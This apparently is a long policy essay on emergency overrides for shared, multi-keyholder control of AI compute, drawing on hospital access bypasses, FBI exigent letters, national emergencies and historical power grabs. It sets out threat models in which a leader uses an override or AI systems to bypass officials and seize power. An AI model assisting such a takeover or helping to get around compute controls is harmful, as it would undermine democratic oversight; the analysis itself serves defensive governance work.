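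Compute also differs from nuclear weapons in that people use it all the time. A missile can sit locked for decades without inconveniencing anyone outside the armed forces. Data centres run hospital systems and commercial services every day, so a slow approval rule would annoy many people long before an emergency and give them more reasons to get around it. But frequent use would also reveal broken procedures sooner. Nobody can test a nuclear launch order by carrying it out, while keyholders who renew compute licences every week would quickly find out if one of them had lost a key.

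## How often are emergency exceptions used without an emergency?

Hospitals, the FBI and American presidents have all had ways to bypass a normal check in an emergency, and all came to use them for ordinary work. The history of nuclear weapons is no guide to how often people would use an emergency exception without good reason, because no commander appears to have used one.

Most of this overuse was meant to get something done sooner, not to seize power. Hospital staff wanted to read up on a patient due the next day, FBI agents wanted phone records sooner, and presidents wanted to impose sanctions or tariffs without waiting for Congress. The equivalent for AI compute would be a ministry using the government key because a project was running late. Such an invocation is stretched, meaning the user knows there is no real emergency. Other invocations are honest mistakes, as when an official takes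 a false alarm for an attack.

### Patient records in Norway

Hospital computer systems limit which patient records each employee can open, usually according to the person's job and ward. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that clinicians need a way around these limits because treatment is hard to predict and, in a crisis, getting the information matters more than privacy. In a typical bypass, the employee enters a reason, the record opens at once, and the system logs who looked at what.

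*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian records system that relied heavily on staff bypassing its normal access limits. It concluded that staff used these bypasses too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Røstad reports that in one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway bypassed the limits 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times a record was opened. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports, apparently from the same research, that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records this way, and that about 45% of users had done so.

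Most use of the bypass was never supposed to be for emergencies, although that later paper describes it as an emergency mechanism. The hospitals had two bypasses. "Actualisation" let clinicians open the record of someone who was not currently their patient for any legitimate work reason, such as a relative's phone call or a late test result. "Emergency access" was for crises. All 54,096 uses were actualisations. Staff used emergency access 67 times that month, or about once for every 800 actualisations.

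The Norwegian figures suggest that people will constantly use an easy bypass if the normal rules don't fit their work, but may rarely use the emergency bypass if they have another way to do non-urgent work. The 67 emergency cases a month are few enough for a reviewer to read, but nobody has published how many were real emergencies.

Norway's auditor general later found that hospitals controlled both bypasses poorly. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* covers tests at four large hospital trusts in 2014. Every trust's system required a reason for bypassing the limits but accepted any word or even a single character. Staff at Oslo University Hospital opened records more than 100 million times a year, yet none of the four trusts searched its logs systematically for snooping. St. Olavs Hospital estimated it made about ten log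 checks a year. All four trusts said manual checks were unlikely to catch anyone.

Bergen's trust was the exception and reviewed its log of emergency access every month. Oslo had also tried using software to find suspicious patterns, in a pilot that ended in 2012. The software scored about 7.3 million record views, marked 150 as especially unusual, and left managers with 29 to follow up. So a hospital can check a heavily used bypass for misuse, though the pilot did not establish how much snooping the software missed.

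An override for AI compute should be easier to monitor than a hospital's override for patient records. Thousands of hospital employees can open a patient's record with a few clicks, while only a handful of officials would hold a government key, and each use would tie up thousands of chips. Officials might use the override a few times a year, so an auditor could study every case. But the hospital experience also suggests that officials will enter a meaningless reason if the system lets them.

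### The FBI's exigent letters

The FBI is a closer comparison, because its staff used an emergency procedure to get around a legal check on the government. After the September 2001 attacks, agents investigating terrorism wanted telephone records quickly. They could normally demand them with a national security letter, which needs a senior official's approval and a link to an authorised investigation, but not a judge. One headquarters unit began sending phone companies "exigent letters" instead. These typically cited "exigent circumstances", asked for the records at once, and promised that a subpoena would follow.

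The unit sent these letters between 2003 and 2006. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) followed two earlier investigations. The first, in 2007, counted at least 739 letters from 2003–2005 alone, covering about 3,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters concerned no emergency, and in many cases nobody had requested the promised subpoena.

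Nobody can say what share of the letters were false alarms or pretexts, because the FBI kept such poor records that it could not tell which ones it had sent in an emergency. Its staff could have taken a few minutes to record the threat, the time and the name of whoever judged it urgent. Without those records, investigators had to rely on what employees remembered years later.

Before long, some FBI staff were skipping even the exigent letter, which had begun as a shortcut around the legal process. Three phone companies had placed employees in the FBI unit's offices, and the Inspector General found that FBI staff obtained records or other information from these employees by e-mail, by telephone, in person and on paper, including post-it notes. In one leak investigation, the FBI used an exigent letter to obtain the phone records of journalists at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

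In *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, the FBI's general counsel, Caproni (2010), told Congress that sending exigent letters was the practice of a single headquarters unit. Most FBI agents never sent one, which matters for judging how common such behaviour is. But a government key for AI compute would probably also belong to one small office, whose staff would work every day with the data centre operators. If those operators came to see officials as colleagues, they might stop asking for the paperwork.

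### Forged emergency requests

Outsiders also abuse emergency exceptions. American law allows a technology company to give police a customer's data without a court order if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Criminals have forged police requests for data under this exception. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who posed as police in 2021. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that fraudulent requests were increasing.

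The best available figure on how many emergency requests are suspect comes from Kodex, a company that screens them for other firms. Kodex told the security journalist Brian Krebs in 2024 that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in a year, and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second round of checks. Some of those 485 may have come from real police officers who made a mistake, and Kodex's customers may receive more forgeries than other companies do. Kodex also sells the checks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

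The forgers exploit the pressure on whoever receives the request. Someone could die if an employee refuses a genuine request, and the employee may never hear about it if they grant a false one. Staff at a data centre would face the same pressure if a caller claimed to speak for the president during an attack. A digital signature would be much harder to fake than a letter, but it would not help if someone had stolen the key or if the operator accepted orders by phone when the signing system was down.

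### American national emergencies

About 50 national emergencies are in force in the United States. Each gives the president powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies, and many have lasted more than ten years. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. Presidents have also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for 25 years in a row, most recently President Trump in September 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

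Trump had declared 23 national emergencies by late August 2026, more than any other president, according to *Спецрежимный президент* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The latest at that point, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), restricts foreign-made electrical equipment that an enemy could use for sabotage or cyberattacks. The danger is real, but the order is a precaution about what utilities buy and does not imply that the grid was under attack at the time.

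Most of these emergencies exist to support economic sanctions, for example on people who finance a war or supply a weapons programme. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president impose such sanctions only after declaring an emergency, so presidents declare one even when they expect the problem to last for decades. Because Congress relied on this procedure instead of creating an ordinary one for long-term sanctions, the number of emergencies partly reflects how it wrote the law.

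A declared national emergency would be a useless trigger for an AI override in the United States, because at least one has been in effect continuously since 1979. The law would have to name the particular events that allow the president to use the government key, such as an attack in progress on the power grid.

### What courts do with emergency claims

Judges have recently ruled against several emergency claims, usually without deciding whether the emergency was real. The largest case concerned tariffs that Trump imposed under the 1977 Act. In early 2025 he taxed imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking among other threats. In April he extended tariffs to nearly every country, citing the trade deficit, which the United States has run every year since the 1970s.

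The US Court of International Trade ruled against both sets of tariffs in May 2025. It held that the trafficking tariffs did not "deal with" the emergency, as the Act requires, because they only pressured other governments to act. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not allow a president to impose tariffs at all. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether drug trafficking or the trade deficit was an emergency, and its ruling left both declarations in place.

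By then the first tariffs were a year old, and importers had paid well over $100 billion. The government could not undo a year of AI work the way it can refund money.

One judge did examine the facts after Trump sent National Guard troops to Portland, Oregon, in autumn 2025. He had relied on a law that covers rebellions and situations in which the president cannot enforce federal law with regular forces. Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, compared his claim that the law applied with police records of the protests and found it "simply untethered to the facts". Two of the three judges on an appeals panel then sided with Trump, partly because they thought courts owe a president great deference on such questions, but the wider appeals court later set their decision aside. Immergut had police records to check the claim against, whereas a judge reviewing an AI override might have only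 the government's secret account of a cyberattack.

### Why most invocations could be false

Even a fairly disciplined government could end up with an override that it mostly uses without an emergency, because real emergencies of this kind are rare. Let g be the number of genuine invocations a year and f the number of mistaken or stretched ones. The share that are genuine is

g / (g + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency requires the override once every two years, so g is 0.5, and that officials also misuse it five times a year. Operators would then receive eleven orders every two years, ten of them unjustified, so only about 9% of invocations (0.5 / 5.5) would be genuine.

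| Mistaken or stretched invocations a year | Share of invocations that are genuine |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 20 | 2% |

Even with screening, most successful invocations can be unjustified. Suppose a quick check stops 80% of unjustified requests but also blocks one real emergency in twenty. Unjustified invocations would fall from five a year to one, but genuine ones would still make up only 32% of the total. To raise that share to about two-thirds, the check would have to stop 95% of unjustified requests.

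The override may be worth having even if few invocations are genuine, because one real emergency could matter more than ten needless uses. The greater danger is that needless uses make a power grab harder to recognize. Suppose someone attempts one through the override once in 20 years. At the rates above, the operators would see about 111 invocations in that time, of which 10 would be real emergencies, 100 would be mistakes or shortcuts, and one would be the attempted power grab. Staff who had seen a hundred unnecessary invocations end harmlessly would have little reason to stop the next one.

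The figure of five unjustified uses a year may be too high if several people have to agree to each use. In all four of the emergency actions described earlier, Arbitrum's security council was responding to a theft, a software flaw or a specific threat. Its members needed one another's signatures, and other users of the network could see what they did. A president who could act alone and whose log was classified would face neither restraint.

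### Overuse as a sign of a slow normal route

A defender of overrides could reply that people bypass a check when it doesn't work. On this view, heavy use of a government key would be a reason to get faster decisions from the keyholders, and taking the key away would only leave urgent work undone.

Magnussen and Stavik, who compared two ways of controlling access in Norwegian hospitals, found that staff used emergency features extensively in everyday work. They expected that tying access to decisions about a patient's treatment, instead of to wards, would reduce the problem and save staff a considerable amount of time. In 2008, the Norwegian researchers Andresen and Aasland surveyed 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Of these, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing part of their work, and 17.6% admitted to having read a patient's record at least once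 out of curiosity or for another reason they considered improper.

That defence is weaker for the FBI's letters. Some of them had no connection to any open investigation, so those requests would have failed under the normal procedure, however fast it was. The law also already let phone companies hand over records in a life-threatening emergency, so an agent facing a real emergency of that kind could have asked for them on that basis.

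To tell a slow normal route from a stretched exception, a government would need to record more than the number of invocations. The most useful facts are these:

| What to record | If keyholders are too slow | If users are stretching the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the user asked the keyholders first | Often, and waited for an answer | Rarely |
| Whether keyholders, shown the job later, would have approved it | Nearly always | Often not |
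| How soon anyone acted on the results | Within hours | Days later, or never |
| When the invocations happen | Mostly when keyholders are hard to reach | At any time, including office hours |
| What happens after keyholders become faster | Invocations fall sharply | Invocations barely change |

The last comparison is the most informative because it tests the explanation directly. A government could put keyholders on call around the clock for one kind of work, such as cyber defence, and leave the old arrangements in place for another. If officials still used the override for cyber defence just as often, slow keyholders would not be the cause. But with only a few uses a year, it could take years to see a difference, so auditors would also have to examine individual cases closely. Keyholders who review a job afterwards may be too generous, since by then they know whether it did any harm.

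Fewer uses of the override would not prove that the problem had gone away. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway began basing access to records on treatment decisions in 2012, and its staff complained that they had to use the bypass too often. The hospital responded by giving them wider ordinary access than it had planned. This shortens the bypass log only because staff can now open more records without the bypass. Keyholders could similarly reduce override use by pre-authorising the work officials most often used it for.

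## Do emergency powers help leaders seize power?

Democracies are more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times, and several leaders have used emergency powers to make themselves dictators. It is much harder to show that the powers caused the decline, because a leader who wants to dismantle a democracy will use whatever legal tools are available and might have succeeded without emergency powers.

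A state of emergency gives a government temporary extra powers, usually at the expense of parliament, the courts and individual rights. Nine out of ten national constitutions allow one. An emergency override for AI compute would be much narrower, since a government could not use its key to close newspapers or suspend the right to a trial. But both let one office act without the consent it would normally need. Officials mostly overuse emergency exceptions for convenience. A power grab would be rare but might need only one use.

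### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the estimate to 75%. They used ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that asks more than 3,000 experts how democratic each country is, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Their summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), counts 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down.

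Both estimates are relative. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But when an emergency coincided with a serious decline, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

The risk of abuse also depends on the reason for the emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found a link between democratic decline and emergencies over man-made events at home, but no link for emergencies that followed natural disasters. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

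In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied 850 emergencies. They found that civil liberties and institutions returned to their earlier level very quickly in a fair share of countries, but that recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), they and Mahdi Khesali checked 853 declarations against each country's constitution and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies and after political turmoil. The rest were not necessarily harmless, because a government can do a great deal of damage while following the rules.

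### Do stronger powers save lives?

People accept these risks because they expect a government with more power to handle a crisis better. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this expectation using data on natural disasters, which no government can stage. Their study, now a chapter of their book *State of Emergency* (2024), covers 1990 to 2011 and has up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. Each observation is one country in one year when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand.

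They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easy it is to declare an emergency: who can do so, who must agree, and which events justify it. The others concern what the executive gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(killed) = α + β · ln(affected) + γ · powers + controls

where "affected" is the number of people the disaster affected and "powers" is the constitution's score. If stronger powers saved lives, γ would be negative. For the powers the executive gains, it was positive, so more people died in disasters of similar size where the executive could do more. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

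Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments exploit disasters for other purposes. Their result is good evidence against assuming that more power brings better relief, but weaker evidence that the powers themselves cause deaths. Deaths followed the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency, though these estimates were imprecise. If using the powers caused deaths, more people should have died where governments used them.

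The countries may also differ in other ways, because people choose their constitutions. In separate work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disaster-prone countries give their governments less discretion in an emergency, while countries with a recent coup give them more. Disaster-prone countries may also have had more practice at rescuing people. In the study of deaths, however, they found almost no relationship between a constitution's score and the share of people affected by disasters, which makes this explanation less likely.

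The finding is weak evidence about whether an override would help in a cyberattack. It is unsurprising that the power to censor newspapers saved no lives, since censorship doesn't help rescue people from collapsed buildings. But defenders of a power grid might lack computing power, and an override could give them ten thousand chips.

### Why the correlation may mislead

Crises can cause both emergencies and democratic decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis. An economic crisis can also bring an authoritarian leader to power without any emergency. Ambitious leaders are another shared cause, because they look for reasons to declare emergencies and also attack courts and newspapers by other means. Lührmann and Rooney allow for a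 shared cause when they compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse.

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency that lasted two years. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority. But *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding* (Tortolini, 2026) dates the start of Turkey's democratic decline to 2011 and argues that the emergency accelerated it.

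The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea likewise concludes that emergencies sped up democratic decline. The researchers chose countries where democracy had already deteriorated, so they could trace how emergency powers contributed but not how often emergencies do harm. They note that democracy can also collapse without emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively attributes most of the danger to the growth of the security services and the rise of populist politics rather than to emergency powers.

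In Peltz's results, states of emergency after natural disasters don't appear to precede democratic decline. Because disasters happen under ambitious and unambitious leaders alike, this is partial evidence that emergency powers alone aren't enough to ruin a democracy. The powers probably still matter once a political conflict is under way, since countries recover more slowly when the executive has gained more power. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil*, also found that civil liberties fell further when a coup led to a state of emergency. These studies suggest that emergency powers more often speed up a power grab than start one.

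### What the law added in four countries

Statistics cannot show what a particular leader would have done without an emergency clause, but individual cases give some idea because they show whose agreement the leader no longer needed.

| Emergency | Who could declare it | Who else could lawfully end it | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, February 1933 | President, with a minister's signature | Parliament, though the president could dissolve it | Until 1945 |
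| Philippines, September 1972 | President alone | Nobody named in the clause | Over eight years |
| India, June 1975 | President, on the prime minister's advice | Parliament, by refusing approval within two months | 21 months |
| South Korea, December 2024 | President, after a cabinet discussion | A majority of all members of parliament | Six hours |

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights and take the measures needed to restore public order. President Friedrich Ebert used it more than 100 times in the early 1920s, partly to defend the new republic against uprisings. In July 1930 parliament rejected the budget plans of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree, and when parliament voted to cancel the decree, he dissolved parliament and issued a new decree. By 1932 there were more than ten emergency decrees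 for every law parliament passed.

In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state, along with its police. Prussia's ministers went to court instead of ordering the police to resist. When Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to rule by decree, and no independent Prussian government remained to oppose him. A day after the parliament building burned in February, a new decree suspended basic rights, and police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. In March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament. The act needed a two-thirds majority, which was easier to reach with the Communist members in prison or in hiding.

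Article 48 let police and civil servants treat the arrests as ordinary duties. It did not give Hitler his voters, his private army or the conservative allies who made him chancellor.

**The Philippines.** President Ferdinand Marcos's second and final term was due to end in December 1973. The constitution let him declare martial law without anyone's consent if there was a rebellion or an imminent danger of one. He announced it on 23 September 1972, after soldiers had begun arresting his opponents. Marcos cited a Communist insurgency, which was real, and an attack on the car of his defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile. Enrile said in 1986 that the attack had been staged, though he later denied this.

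Martial law allowed Marcos to close Congress and silence the press before either could organise against him. It could not give him another term, so he introduced a new constitution and claimed that citizens' assemblies, which often voted by a show of hands, had approved it. Most Supreme Court judges thought this broke the rules for ratification, but the court let it stand, and Marcos kept power until 1986.

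On 12 June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and cancelled her seat in parliament. On the night of 25 June the president signed a proclamation of emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance". By morning, police had arrested opposition leaders and officials had cut the electricity to newspapers in Delhi. The cabinet heard about the proclamation only after the president had signed it.

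India already had a law that allowed detention without trial. The emergency added censorship, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment in court while the emergency lasted. Gandhi's government also amended the constitution to limit judges' power to review an emergency, but a later parliament reversed the change. Gandhi called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. *When Democracy Breaks* treats India as one of the clearest cases of a broken democracy rebuilding itself, whereas democracy returned to Germany only after defeat in war.

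South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. About an hour later the military banned political activity, according to Reuters' *Key events in South Korean ex-President Yoon's route from martial law* (2026). Yoon wanted to stop the opposition from blocking his programme, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains, and he sent troops to keep lawmakers out of the National Assembly.

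At about 1 a.m., lawmakers in the 300-seat National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. Eighteen of the votes came from Yoon's own party, according to The Independent's *A look at major events that led to ex-South Korean president's conviction*. The constitution requires the president to comply with such a vote, and martial law formally ended at 4:30 a.m. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. It ruled that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*).

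South Korea's martial law clause let President Yoon send soldiers to parliament without first persuading lawmakers, but it also let them cancel his order quickly and lawfully. The vote to cancel it might still have failed if the troops had been more determined. The Israel Democracy Institute credits its success to crowds of citizens, parliamentary staff and "some hesitation within the security forces".

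In all four countries, the leaders already had ambition and armed force. The law gave these leaders a head start over their opponents and gave officials a reason to obey.

### How an override could do the same for compute

The argument that an override would make a power grab easier depends on five premises:

1. Without an override, anyone who wants to misuse a large amount of compute needs accomplices, such as five of nine keyholders.
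2. An override replaces those accomplices with one office, whose order looks lawful.
3. Data centre staff are more likely to obey an order that looks lawful than one that is openly illegal.
4. Keyholders lose the moment at which they could refuse, and can only try to stop work that has begun.
5. The work can do lasting harm before they stop it.

The first premise holds only if the normal lock is strong. If a government can already get around the five-signature rule by controlling the operator, an override gives it little extra power. But if the chips themselves check the signatures, an override may be its only quick way to use the compute.

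The second premise is true of a government key by design, but only partly true of an emergency rule that accepts two signatures instead of five. Under that rule, a president would still need at least one other person unless the president held both keys.

Evidence for the third premise comes from Prussia's ministers, who had a large police force and chose to go to court, and from the officials who cut off Delhi's newspapers. South Korea shows that a formal order does not guarantee obedience. No experiment has measured how much difference legality makes to data centre staff, but the quantity that matters is

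added risk = P(staff obey an override) − P(staff obey the same order without one)

Suppose staff would obey an openly illegal order 10% of the time, but would obey 80% of the time if an override made the order look lawful. The override then raises the chance that they obey by 70 percentage points. In a country where frightened staff would obey the openly illegal order 75% of the time, it raises that chance by only 5 points. On these invented figures, an override does the most damage where officials are most willing to refuse illegal orders, which is also where a power grab is otherwise least likely to succeed.

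Data centre staff matter less if the chips check the signature and the president's office can submit the job itself. They may then have nothing to decide, and they might not find out what the job was for.

Korean lawmakers faced the problem in the fourth premise when more than 150 of them had to get past soldiers to undo the martial law that the president alone had declared on television. Keyholders can refuse a request beforehand by doing nothing, but to stop a running job they have to learn about it, reach one another and agree, perhaps while the government is blocking their phones.

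The fifth premise depends on what the AI can do. Yoon's soldiers needed hours to surround and enter one building, so parliament acted soon enough when it voted about two and a half hours after his announcement. If the government had instead used AI to break into the army's command network, the same vote could have stopped the chips without returning the network to the army.

An override could also tempt someone who had not planned to seize power. Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. A president with a government key would have such an opportunity every day. Keeping these opportunities rare could prevent many attempts, even if a determined plotter could eventually get past every safeguard.

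### AI and the human limits on presidential power

Leaders who used emergency powers in the twentieth century still needed thousands of people to make arrests, read letters and run prisons. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI removes this limit. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the national security division of the US Justice Department, says the main restraint on presidents has been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, many of whom can delay an order or quietly misread it. AI could read their messages for signs of dissent, check each decision against the president's known views and carry out instructions itself.

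He applies this to emergencies by imagining an attack on the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes emergency powers, and AI begins monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack ends in two days, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. Courts and Congress are too slow to intervene and may not see the secret evidence. Eventually the president's own AI may be assessing whether there is an emergency.

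Rozenshtein's argument strengthens the case against an override. Under shared control, a president who wanted to replace reluctant officials with AI would have to ask keyholders for the chips. An override would let the president bypass the keyholders as well as the officials.

Rozenshtein insists that all of this is possible with existing tools or will be within a few years. His evidence is stronger for surveillance than for replacing officials. For example, he describes how the Trump administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an e-mail about leaving their jobs, but that is much easier than running an agency without those employees. His account of the courts also needs qualifying. He cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of the powers that judges usually defer to, but the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs four months after he wrote. Still, it took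 a year to strike them down, which supports his point about speed.

He asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug", because independent officials and experts protect citizens from tyranny. The same friction delays help in a real emergency, so his argument is a reason to be careful about which delays to remove, but it doesn't show that a country should have no fast route at all.

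### The danger of having no lawful route

Niccolò Machiavelli gave the classic argument for a lawful emergency power in his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517. He praised the Roman Republic for its dictatorship, an office that gave one man temporary power to deal with a crisis. Republics act slowly, he argued, because their officials need one another's agreement. In an emergency, a republic without such a power must either follow its rules and be ruined, or break them. Even if breaking them does good, it sets an example that someone else can follow for bad reasons.

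In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross agrees with Machiavelli that governments facing a catastrophe will do what they think necessary, whatever the law says, and that pretending otherwise weakens respect for law. But Gross worries that emergency powers spread into ordinary government. Unlike Machiavelli, he would sometimes prefer officials to break the law, openly admit it, and let the public decide afterwards whether to forgive or punish them.

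Machiavelli's argument is a reason to build an override for AI compute before anyone needs it. Under Gross's, a president could force the lock open in a disaster, but only by breaking the rules openly and having to answer for it.

Abraham Lincoln's conduct in the American Civil War fits the shared part of their argument, because a real emergency led him to stretch the law and the result became a precedent. The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. When the war began, Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money that Congress had not authorised. The Supreme Court later upheld the blockade, and Rozenshtein begins his list of judges deferring to presidents in emergencies with that decision. Lincoln also did part of what Gross recommends by asking Congress to approve his early measures after the fact.

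Governments also find substitutes for declaring an emergency. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude from the COVID-19 pandemic that executive decrees and states of emergency can substitute for each other. Hungary's government used an ordinary law to create a "state of emergency due to migration", according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Few constitutions lack an emergency clause, so researchers have little to compare, and their results conflict. Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less likely to use repression if their constitutions provided for emergencies. Keith and Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more human rights abuses. The limits might backfire, or people might write them in countries where abuse is already likely.

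The four cases give Machiavelli less support. Each country had a lawful route to emergency powers, but its leader still broke the law. Marcos broke the rules for replacing the constitution. Yoon's decree banned parliamentary activity, which South Korea's martial law clause does not allow. An emergency clause cannot satisfy a leader who really wants to stay in power or silence the opposition. It may still help an honest government, as Article 48 helped Ebert's in the early 1920s, but the next president can use it too.

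Machiavelli and Gross also assume that a government can break its rules if it has to. Lincoln could order a blockade without anyone's signature, but a president's order cannot make a chip accept a licence it is designed to reject. If the lock worked, a government facing a power failure at two in the morning could not break the rules, and the grid would stay down until enough keyholders answered.

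A government that foresaw this would probably prepare its breach. It might refuse to put military data centres under shared control, or keep a large stock of unlocked chips for emergencies. Either would be worse than a limited override, because the government could use those chips every day without declaring an emergency or telling any keyholder. If denying the government an override led to such an exemption, the country would still face delays in using its civilian data centres in an emergency, and leaders could use the military ones to seize power.

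## What limits would make an override harder to abuse?

A law can limit who may trigger an override, how long it lasts, how much compute it unlocks and what that compute may be used for. Constitutions and surveillance laws have used most of these limits for decades, and one dates from ancient Rome. The limits work fairly well against officials who stretch an emergency to save time, but they help against a power grab only if somebody can still refuse before the damage becomes permanent.

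### Who declares the emergency

The Roman Republic gave emergency powers to someone other than the officials who declared the emergency. *The Law of the Exception* (John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, 2004) describes how the Senate asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator, who could serve for six months at most. The consuls then had to take orders from the dictator, so they had little reason to invent a crisis. The system failed once an army could force the choice. After Sulla captured Rome in 82 BC, an assembly made him dictator with no time limit.

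Germany's present constitution also separates the two roles: the government asks for a "state of defence", but the two chambers of parliament declare it, and the lower house needs a two-thirds majority. If an armed attack has begun and parliament cannot act at once, the constitution treats the attack as the declaration. That avoids delay, though somebody still has to decide that an attack is under way.

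American law mostly lets the same person declare an emergency and use the powers that follow. Healy, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, cites a count of more than 130 powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency, most of which need little more than a signature. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, gives the example of President Trump's 2019 emergency declaration to pay for a border wall. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

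For AI compute, the electricity regulator could confirm that the grid was under attack, and the cyber defence agency could then use the override. Neither could do the other's part. This would stop an agency from declaring an emergency because its project was late, but a president who could dismiss the heads of both bodies might control both decisions. A duty judge would be more independent but would probably have to rely on the government's evidence. Power companies could provide other evidence, because they know whether their substations are working and do not report to the president.

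### Expiry and rising majorities

How well an expiry rule limits an override depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency each year by giving notice. Congress can end it only with a resolution that the president may veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border-wall emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

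Reformers want emergency declarations to expire unless Congress approves them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a deadline of about 20 days, and a congressional vote on every yearly renewal. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill in Congress, would have allowed 30 days. Schmidt notes in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that it passed committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress. Either period would be too long for AI compute, where an override would need to expire within hours.

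Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), would also make each extension harder to get than the last. The government could act alone for a week or two. It would then need a simple majority of the legislature for the next two months, 60% for the two months after that, then 70%, and 80% for every later extension. Ackerman wants even a small minority to be able to end an emergency that has gone on too long. South Africa's constitution is milder. It allows a state of emergency for up to 21 days, after which parliament can extend it once by a simple majority and again only with 60%.

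Copying Ackerman's percentages would achieve little in a five-of-nine system. If an extension took seven signatures, the government could ask for an ordinary licence instead, which takes five. It would make more sense for the threshold to start low and rise to five. For example, the government key alone might run the chips for the first four hours, three keyholders might extend that to a day, and any longer use would need five. This would give the government the most freedom at the start, when keyholders are hardest to reach, and less as they become available.

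A leader can get around any time limit by declaring the emergency again. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency in 2016 and kept renewing it while ruling by decree, as The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* recounts. The law should therefore treat a second use of the override for the same events as an extension of the first.

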